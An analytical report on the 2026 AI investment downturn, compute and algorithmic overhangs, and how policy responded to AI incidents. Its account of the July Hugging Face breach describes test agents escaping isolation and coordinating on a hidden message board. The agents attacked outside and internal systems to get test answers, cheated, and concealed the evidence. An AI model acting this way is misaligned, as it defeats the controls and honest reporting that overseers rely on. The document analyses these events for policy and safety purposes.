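Much of the new hardware depends on borrowed money, and investors became more nervous in autumn 2026. Data-centre shares slid in mid-October after a downgrade by Barclays and a warning from Gartner (Kobie 2026, *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*). Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

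The sharpest early fall came on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (Associated Press, via Scripps News, 2026) described a wipeout of companies tied to data centres. *Stock Markets Plunge as Dow Sheds 1,833 Points* (IBTimes UK) reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%, Nvidia fell 9.3%, and the companies in the broader S&P 500 index lost about $3 trillion in value, a figure it took from Reuters.

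Mark MacCarthy and David Klaus think investors had mostly realised that AI revenue would not match the spending, as they write in their opinion piece *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (2026). The October slide supports them because it came before the election. Some people instead blamed the election, in which Democrats did well and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and it probably did make matters worse.

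Shares fell again after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal. By 20 November the seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in about six weeks, according to an AFP analysis in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Shares rallied briefly when Huang returned three days later. AI shares fell again on 4 December, partly over OpenAI's revenue targets, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

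Lenders may matter more than shareholders, since they pay for much of the construction. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy chips, which it rents out. Bonds it issued in April were trading at about 72 cents on the dollar by late November, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can't Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos*. Anthropic was still able to raise $91 billion when it listed its shares that month, enough to pay SpaceX's bill of $3.1 billion a month for more than two years.

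Forecasters still expect spending to rise in 2027. Before the November fall, TrendForce estimated that cloud providers' capital spending may exceed $1.5 trillion that year (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). Gartner expects spending on AI-optimized servers to reach nearly $957 billion (Asianet Newsable, *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*, 2026).

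| Forecaster | What the figure covers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October | Capital spending by nine cloud providers, four of them Chinese | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
| Moody's, after the election | Capital spending by five large US companies and CoreWeave | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Gartner, November | AI servers worldwide | $528 billion | $957 billion |

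These figures overstate the growth in computing power, because some of the extra money will go toward higher memory prices. The bank UBS was already less optimistic in July, when it expected growth in the largest cloud companies' capital spending to slow to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

Orders haven't fallen much yet either. The *Financial Times* calculated that companies supplying data centres had lost $4.2 trillion in market value since June, even though US data-centre construction remained strong and Caterpillar, which makes generators, had a record $78 billion of unfilled orders. Asharq Al-Awsat's *أسهم الشركات المستفيدة من طفرة مراكز البيانات تخسر 4.2 تريليون دولار* reports the analysis and a warning from the investor Paul Kedrosky that some customers may have ordered the same equipment twice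 for fear of a shortage. If he is right, actual demand could be lower than the total of these orders.

### What a bust would leave behind

The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s is the usual comparison. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for internet traffic that hadn't arrived. After the crash, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, most of the new fibre lay unused, and the price of carrying data collapsed, which benefited later internet companies. If AI followed the same course, a slow period caused by a shortage of money would leave a large hardware overhang for whoever had the next good idea.

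Today's chips differ from that fibre because customers are already using them and paying high rents. They would probably keep running even after a crash. Suppose a B200, with cooling and its share of the building, draws two kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Running it then costs about 20 cents an hour, compared with a rent of $9.52. Rents could fall by more than 90% before an owner, or a bankrupt owner's creditors, had much reason to switch it off. A crash is therefore more likely to make chips cheap than idle, and a company with the cash to rent them could still use them for training.

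Data centres take a long time to build, so if investors stopped paying for new ones in January 2027, many of those begun in 2025 and 2026 would still open over the next two years. Moody's counts about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that five large cloud companies have signed but not yet begun, and these would be expensive to abandon. Supply would keep growing while demand weakened, so the overhang would probably be largest in 2027 and 2028. After that, few new data centres would open, and the overhang would shrink as the old chips wore out or became outdated.

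A slowdown that begins with local opposition would work differently, because it stops data centres from being built before anyone fills them with chips. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that support a pause on data centres. They quote Kedrosky's suggestion that the backlash might save companies "from themselves" by preventing them from building far more than they can use. In *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (2026), Ma reports a similar view from a Wall Street veteran, who thinks limits on construction could make the boom last longer. A gentler boom would leave a smaller glut of chips. But MacCarthy and Klaus expect AI companies to respond by training less and serving customers more, which would leave more chips that could later be switched back to training.

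Idle chips also become outdated much faster than idle fibre. Engineers could make old cable carry more data by fitting better equipment at each end, whereas an old chip never gets faster. At recent rates of improvement, a chip made five years later would do about six times as many calculations per dollar. Old chips would still be useful if they were nearly free, but all of them together would provide only a small part of the computing power a rich developer could buy.

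Buildings and grid connections last longer than chips, so they are closer to the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s, which was still useful years later. A developer who found a missing idea for AGI in 2032 might be able to fill empty, powered sites with new chips in about six months, whereas today it might wait years for electricity. But chipmakers would have to be able to supply the chips. After several years of weak demand, they might have closed production lines or never built new ones, and an advanced plant takes four or five years to build.

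## Whether algorithms keep improving when computing power does not

Unlike chips and data centres, ideas cost nothing to keep, so a stock of them could last through a very long delay. But AI researchers learn which ideas work mainly by running experiments on chips. An algorithmic overhang can build up only if methods keep improving while large training runs are delayed. Whether they do matters most when the delay comes from deliberate restraint, because a cap on training runs might still allow smaller experiments. It also matters in a chip shortage, when experiments compete with customers for the same machines.

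### Why research needs chips

Researchers usually can't confirm by reasoning alone that a new training method is better. They train one small model with the method and one without, compare the two, and repeat the test at larger sizes, because a method that helps a small model may not help a big one. These experiments take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development computing power on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

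Economists use production functions to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research, one common choice is:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is the computing power available for research, and L is the research labour from people and AI systems. The examples here set α, the weight on computing power, at 0.5, so both inputs count equally. ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, no amount of one input can fully make up for a shortage of the other.

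Call today's computing power 1 and today's labour 1, so that today's pace is also 1. Suppose AI then supplies more and more labour while the number of chips stays the same. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the pace approaches a ceiling:

highest possible Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace. The table also gives the pace for smaller amounts of labour. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

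| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times today's | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

The columns barely differ in the top row, so we can learn very little about ρ from how much AI helps researchers today. They differ greatly in the lower rows, where AI would be doing nearly all the work. The ceiling applies to the pace at a given moment, so progress would slow even after reaching it if ideas keep getting harder to find.

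### Which value fits AI research

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued from this formula that AI couldn't speed up its own improvement for long without more chips. They used a ρ of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing. Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. He doubts any of them applies to AI.

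One of his reasons is that these studies usually compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of a factory hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everybody at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times. If they are right, ρ can't be as low as −0.4 with equal weights, because that would cap the speedup at 5.7 times, but eight guesses are weak evidence for ruling out any value.

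Davidson also points out that long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to 0. A factory that takes on extra staff can't do much with them next year, but over decades its owners can redesign production around them. He thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks, by running smaller experiments, abandoning bad ones early and tuning every part of the software. After discussing such possibilities with AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

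Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A method that halves the computing power needed for a model of a given ability doubles the number of experiments they can run at that ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson answers that this number has fallen for ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. The number of researchers rose steeply over the same period, which may have partly compensated. But if ρ were −1, extra researchers would have helped very little, so his answer counts against the most pessimistic values of ρ.

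Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research staff and computing power substitute for each other, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it that the two inputs looked like good substitutes, with an estimate equivalent to a ρ of about 0.6. But when the researchers allowed for the growing size of frontier models, by counting experiments near that size instead of raw computing power, the two looked like nearly perfect complements. In that case, extra labour would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

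These opposite results are based on only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The two figures may be based on different definitions of "training". Either way, the data can't show which model is right.

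Their second model implies that a cap on the size of training runs might speed up research on methods for permitted runs. If researchers are short of experiments near the size of the largest permitted run, a cap eases the shortage, because that size stays fixed while companies install more chips. If computing power keeps growing at the recent rate of about 3.3-fold a year, companies could run roughly eleven times as many experiments of that size after two years, though they still could not run any above the cap.

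Davidson's overall estimate is a 10–40% chance that AI raises effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year with no new hardware. More recent theory hasn't narrowed that range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models when AI can replace human research labour but deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

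### How fast methods have improved

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of pretraining from 2012 to 2023, gives the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold fall each year in the training compute needed for a given ability. It concludes that algorithms improved faster than most other software but contributed less than the growth in computing power.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made a newer estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and placed 179 models on it. To separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe, so differences in ability should mostly reflect differences in computing power. Frontier models improved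 by more than this relationship predicts, and the researchers attributed the excess to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, with a range from no reduction to fiftyfold.

The range is so wide mainly because the estimated reduction is four or five times a year in two of the families and twenty in the third, a difference the researchers couldn't explain. Looking only at the models with the best algorithms at each date, regardless of overall ability, they estimate a reduction of about nine times a year.

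MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, where Shulman and Salamon worked. By the paper's estimate, the least training compute that any model had used to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year among models from 2023 to 2025.

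| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Fall in compute each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pretraining compute for a given ability | 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Ability of frontier models beyond what their compute predicts | To 2025 | 6 times (1–50) |
| Ho and colleagues | The same, for models with the best algorithms | To 2025 | 9 times (3–40) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model so far to reach each ability, including later training stages | 2023–2025 | 16–60 times |

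The catch-up figure is higher partly because it includes later training stages, which have improved a great deal since 2023. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a company that follows knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and may be able to train its model on a stronger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to have been trained this way.

Catch-up progress is therefore good evidence of how well a cap would hold, but weak evidence of how fast the frontier would advance during a pause. If a level of ability needed 10²⁷ calculations when a cap began, and the requirement fell sixteenfold in a year, other companies could then reach that level with about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations. Copying could take them only as far as the best models from before the cap.

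Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all between threefold and fourfold a year. They are Epoch's pretraining figure, which measures training compute, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the falling price of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Estimates made in such different ways could easily agree by coincidence.

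Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would have improved frontier models by about 0.3 units a year on their scale if training compute had stayed constant, compared with the actual 0.55 units a year. On that estimate, a pause that froze the size of training runs would leave a little over half the usual rate of progress. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5, and the calculation assumes that researchers would have found the same methods without ever-larger runs.

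### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt that assumption. A threefold gain each year compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to trace that gain to specific inventions. They changed one component of a small modern language model at a time and measured how much computing power the model then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Even with published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

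They then compared Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, with the older LSTMs at several sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training runs, they estimated that it would need about 350 times less. The researchers calculated that the switch to Transformers, together with a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data, accounts for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured in orders of magnitude. Both changes save proportionally more computing power in larger runs.

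Small experiments can mislead developers about larger training runs. In 2020, researchers recommended putting most additional computing power into bigger models and little into more data. Later work traced this mistake partly to the small size of their experiments. Developers under a cap on computing power could make similar mistakes about the runs they planned for after the cap, and discover them only when they did those runs.

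Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would get less out of existing methods and find it harder to recognise the next important one. But their evidence has weaknesses. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than frontier models, so the most important figures are extrapolations. Most of the effect also comes from a single change of architecture, and they didn't study reinforcement learning, the basis of much recent progress.

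Cunningham and colleagues, however, report that better algorithms had cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, 700-fold by 2026. That is a speedup of about 2.5 times a year, at a scale that is now tiny. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any of the speedup. Researchers who work towards one famous target may find tricks that help nowhere else, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that algorithms barely improve at a fixed size.

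Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, accept that past gains depended on scale and offer two explanations for it. Perhaps methods simply need larger runs to be useful. They illustrate this with an extreme formula:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If a cap holds T at 1 and A is already 1, better algorithms don't increase ability. Suppose the cap ends and T rises 40-fold. Ability then rises 40-fold if A is still 1, or 400-fold if researchers somehow raised A to 10 during the cap. The algorithmic overhang in this example is a factor of ten, but only if researchers could develop methods for training runs they weren't allowed to try.

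Their other explanation is that researchers looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. During a long freeze, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. Progress would then continue, possibly after a slow start while people changed direction. Some of the new methods might also work in larger runs, which would leave an unplanned overhang.

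### Reasoning models as a small overhang

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, an early reasoning model. Developers trained such models by having them attempt each problem many times, writing out their steps, and adjusting them to make the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The companies already had the chips, but had lacked a good way to use more computing power to improve models' reasoning.

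Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the new approach improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, although it made them much more expensive to run. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase would have taken about a year and a half.

Scores on the scale that Ho and colleagues built tell a similar story:

| Model | Release | Estimated ability |
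|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 |

From GPT-4o to o1, ability rose by 0.51 in about seven months. Before April 2024, the frontier had risen by 0.35 a year, so this was nearly a year and a half of progress at the old pace. The catch-up was therefore about 2.5 times as fast as earlier progress. Over the next eight months, the rate fell to about 1.6 times the old pace.

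Companies adopted the method quickly. In the data of Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute. It's harder to say how fast companies increased the computing power they spent on the method, because they publish little about it. Cunningham and colleagues list such figures among the data they would like companies to release.

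Reasoning models may not explain all of the faster progress. Ho and colleagues used a program to search for the date when the trend changed, and it selected April 2024, five months before the o1 preview. It estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. The program also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. METR's separate data show task lengths doubling every four months instead of every seven, starting sometime in 2024. This makes pure chance a less likely explanation, though the two datasets share many models.

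Part of the acceleration may have been a recovery from a slow year. Claude 3 Opus scored only slightly higher than GPT-4 had a year earlier, so almost any progress afterwards would have looked fast. Ordinary scaling also continued, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which didn't use the new method, scored 2.09, well above GPT-4o but below o1. The benchmarks probably lean towards maths and reasoning, where the new models were strongest. Much of the gain came from models working longer on each question, so some of the improvement was due to extra spending on running them.

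The faster rate of progress persisted through most of 2025, probably because companies kept buying chips and giving more of them to the new method. If the method had only used up a fixed stock of spare capacity, progress should have jumped and then returned to its old rate. The episode looks like a modest overhang followed by a lasting change in what developers could do with new hardware. It is only weak evidence about a ten-year stall, because chips had accumulated for just a few years and companies had used them heavily throughout.

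### How much AI research AI now does

AI labour is the input that has changed most since Davidson wrote. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive in early 2026, and Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean better research, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding tool merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

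AI also seems to be getting better at choosing what to work on. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about the next step in a research project with those of its researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. The Washington think tank IFP reports that, in five to seven days, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety and two human researchers achieved 23%. These results come from companies that benefit when their models look impressive, and they cover problems that a computer can score.

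According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. METR tested how much agents gain as they spend more on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train quickly. Human effort cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but gained almost nothing after the first few thousand dollars. One run of one task doesn't establish a general rule, but it suggests that agents pick the easy improvements and then get stuck. If so, a company couldn't replace scarce chips by running more agents.

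Sources disagree on whether all this has sped up AI progress as a whole. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarks show a new, steeper trend since Mythos, but Epoch's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's later, partly redacted report on Anthropic supports the company's view.

Under the production function, the findings may be compatible. If AI has made research labour four times as productive and computing power is unchanged, algorithmic progress would be 1.6 to 2 times as fast for all the values of ρ in the earlier table. If algorithms provide a little over half of all progress, as the constant-compute estimate implies, overall progress would be only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. An increase of that size could take a while to show in noisy benchmark data, and it would be smaller if ideas were getting harder to find. According to METR's survey, most staff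 also aren't four times as productive.

Faster AI progress wouldn't by itself show that it had begun to feed on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how improvements pass from one generation of AI to the next and compares the strength of this feedback with how quickly research gets harder. In the model, progress can be rapid even when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, and the feedback can become strong enough before anyone notices an acceleration. When METR surveyed superforecasters and AI experts in August 2025, their median estimates of the probability that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 were 8% and 20%, respectively. Those forecasts predate the 2026 evidence.

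### Which ideas a cap would store up

Under a cap on the size of training runs, companies would put a method that works at every scale into their next permitted run, so it would add nothing to the algorithmic overhang. A method that helps only in much larger runs would have to wait, but researchers may never discover that it works. Either kind of progress, on its own, would leave fairly few unused ideas.

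The stock of unused methods would come mostly from those whose value at large scale researchers can predict from smaller runs. The Transformer might have been one, since its advantage over the LSTM was already growing across the small sizes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. A team that noticed this could have planned to use the Transformer in a much bigger run. A complete ban on training new frontier models would leave a larger stock, since even methods that work at every scale would go unused.

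If algorithmic progress depends on growing training runs, the middle estimate in the debate over the 32,000-fold overhang could shrink. In that estimate, algorithms contributed a factor of 27 to a total of about 630. If 88% of that progress, in orders of magnitude, disappeared when runs stopped growing, algorithms would improve by only about 14% a year and the total would be about 35. This calculation assumes that future progress will resemble one past change in architecture, and the GPT-2 result suggests that it removes too much. The true total could lie almost anywhere between 35 and 630.

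The AI Futures Project's option of leaving 5% of computing power for making models more capable could cut the computing power available for research to a tenth, so fewer ideas would build up than under a cap. In the production function, algorithmic progress would then slow to between 18% and 32% of its earlier pace if labour stayed the same. Unlimited AI labour could raise it to 3.2 times the earlier pace if ρ is −0.2, but only to 57% of that pace if ρ is −0.4. Whether AI researchers could make up for the lost computing power therefore depends on ρ, which nobody has managed to measure. This uncertainty may be one reason why some proposals also limit the use of AI in research.

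If companies could move more chips into research during a pause, ρ would matter much less. With three times the computing power and ten times the labour, algorithms would improve about five times as fast for every value of ρ in the table. If the supply of chips kept growing at its recent rate, companies would have the extra computing power in about a year. Under a cap that limited only the size of training runs, the models companies could still train could therefore improve very rapidly, and governments might have to keep lowering the cap to hold abilities steady.

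A chip shortage is more like the rule that restricts research computing, because companies would have to cut experiments, among other things. When the research itself is hard, few ideas are left unused.

A long list of untested ideas may help less than it seems to, because some improvements partly do the same job. Gundlach and colleagues found that the improvements they studied would have made training 21.7 times as efficient if their gains had multiplied, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Developers who came out of a pause with a list of promising methods would need several large training runs to find out which ones worked together at full size.

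## What deployment and warning shots have taught so far

The possible downsides of delaying AGI include idle chips and untried methods, while the main benefit people hope for is experience. If weaker systems stay in use for longer, they should produce more warning shots, which are harmful or alarming AI incidents, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. People should also have more time to learn from each one.

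An incident only helps if somebody notices it, works out correctly why it happened, and changes rules or working practices before much stronger systems arrive. These steps take calendar time, so slower AI progress should make them easier, whether the slowdown comes from hard research, a shortage of chips or money, a missing idea or deliberate restraint. Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, thinks the world used to get this time automatically. Because people did the research, months passed between new models, and researchers used those months to study each model's abilities while others strengthened their defences. By August 2026 he thought AI was already improving faster than society could adapt.

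The accidents of 2026 are a hard test of whether people learn from such events, because progress was fast that year. If people failed to learn from them, that wouldn't prove they would also fail on a slower path.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got round the controls meant to isolate them during a test of their hacking skills. They shared information on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. These figures come from *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). The agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off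 its usual safeguards to see what the models were capable of.

People inside OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the attack. By 26 May the models had reached the open internet, and a team noticed. On 27 June another team, following up an automated alert, found activity linked to the message board. On 5 July the board failed, and the outage triggered a security incident. The attack came on 11 July, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening.

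More than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the attack. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company admitted some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Staff had noticed several pieces of the problem, but nobody seems to have put them together. It's hard to blame this on the pace of progress alone, because six weeks was long enough to ask why a test model was on the internet. A company under less pressure might have had more people free to ask. But extra years would help with this kind of failure only if companies used some of that time to improve monitoring.

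OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July, and other developers then reviewed their own records. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and Meta reported a smaller incident. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar cases there have been. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, is quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* as saying he believed the breach was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies can choose whether to report such incidents.

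### Working out why it happened

Three days after the disclosure, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for the full details and for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences. OpenAI published its report on 26 August. METR released a longer one at the same time, after its researchers had investigated the incident with a colleague from Redwood Research.

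The outside investigators found a fairly clear explanation. OpenAI's staff had accidentally given the agents impossible tasks. The agents found a way to pass by cheating, wrongly believed that the grading system would fail them for it, and worked together to hide the evidence.

But the investigation was small. Three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts and over a million message-board entries. They couldn't read it all, so they relied on AI models similar to those involved in the breach. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said these models often believed the rogue agents' reasoning too readily. OpenAI also limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July and didn't give them the unreleased model. On their last visit they received fuller data, which changed their picture of events a great deal. Buck Shlegeris, who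 runs Redwood, thinks the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems may matter more than the part his colleague was allowed to study.

OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders in at all, and five weeks is quick for an inquiry into something so complicated. But there was very little time to act on the findings, because OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, on 3 September, eight days after the reports came out.

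### What companies, governments and voters did

The table counts time from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| Date | Response | Time taken | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 2 days | No. It was still in committee in late November |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report and plans for better monitoring | 5 weeks | Only OpenAI, for as long as it chooses |
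| September | Members of both houses introduce a ban on superintelligence | 6–10 weeks | No |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology chiefs sign an accord on AI safety | 10 weeks | No. It is voluntary |
| 3 November | Voters approve 40 of 41 measures against data centres | 15 weeks | Yes, data-centre builders in the places that voted |
| 16 November | The US Commerce Department limits Chinese developers' use of chips in foreign data centres | 17 weeks | Yes, but the rule concerns China, not the breach |
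| November | House members form an AI safety caucus | About 4 months | No |

Companies acted first, and they could reverse any of these decisions. OpenAI improved its monitoring and paused some of its training. In late September it also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra just before its planned release because of alignment failures, according to thezvi's *AI #188*. Holding back a finished product is probably the best evidence that the breach changed how the company behaved. Anthropic built Siren, which tests whether agents will try to escape from 26 isolated environments. But by 26 November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Google had released Gemini Neon, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Most of the public responses were still proposals when these stronger systems arrived.

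Companies' earlier promises turned out to be weak. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their own commitments. OpenAI, for example, had said in 2025 that if a model reached a "critical" level of danger, it would halt further development until it had strong safeguards. Sanders argued that this point had come. OpenAI had locked down Astra and taken extra precautions, but it did not want a long pause. Rodriguez (2026), who presents an 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that companies rarely stop alone because each week a company waits, a rival can win its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's framework also says it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

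The accord of 29 September covers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It mostly asks companies to have internal and external auditors check their safety work, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Its supporters called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. It may still be useful, because it gave rival companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards.

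Members of Congress introduced many bills, but none became law. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it would not have covered the July breach that inspired it, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

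The FRONTIER Act is better suited to the breach. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a company's development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). In August, Subramanyam hoped for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 1 December, the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was still rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

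The Commerce Department showed how fast a government can act when it already has the power. On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials regarded a former executive of a major Nvidia customer as a Chinese asset. Eighteen days later the department issued its rule on foreign data centres, and a week after that it placed the customer on a trade blacklist. It didn't have to wait for Congress because it already controlled chip exports, but no American agency has similar authority over how a company tests its own models.

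### When disasters change policy

John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready-made proposal and favourable politics coincide, usually for a short time. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared American responses to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that a disaster affects policy more when an organised group of experts already has proposals to push, as earthquake scientists did.

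Two well-known cases fit this account. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than a hundred Americans, and Congress passed a drug-safety law the following June. Senators had been debating a version of it since 1933. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act followed 17 months later, after more than a decade of failed bills.

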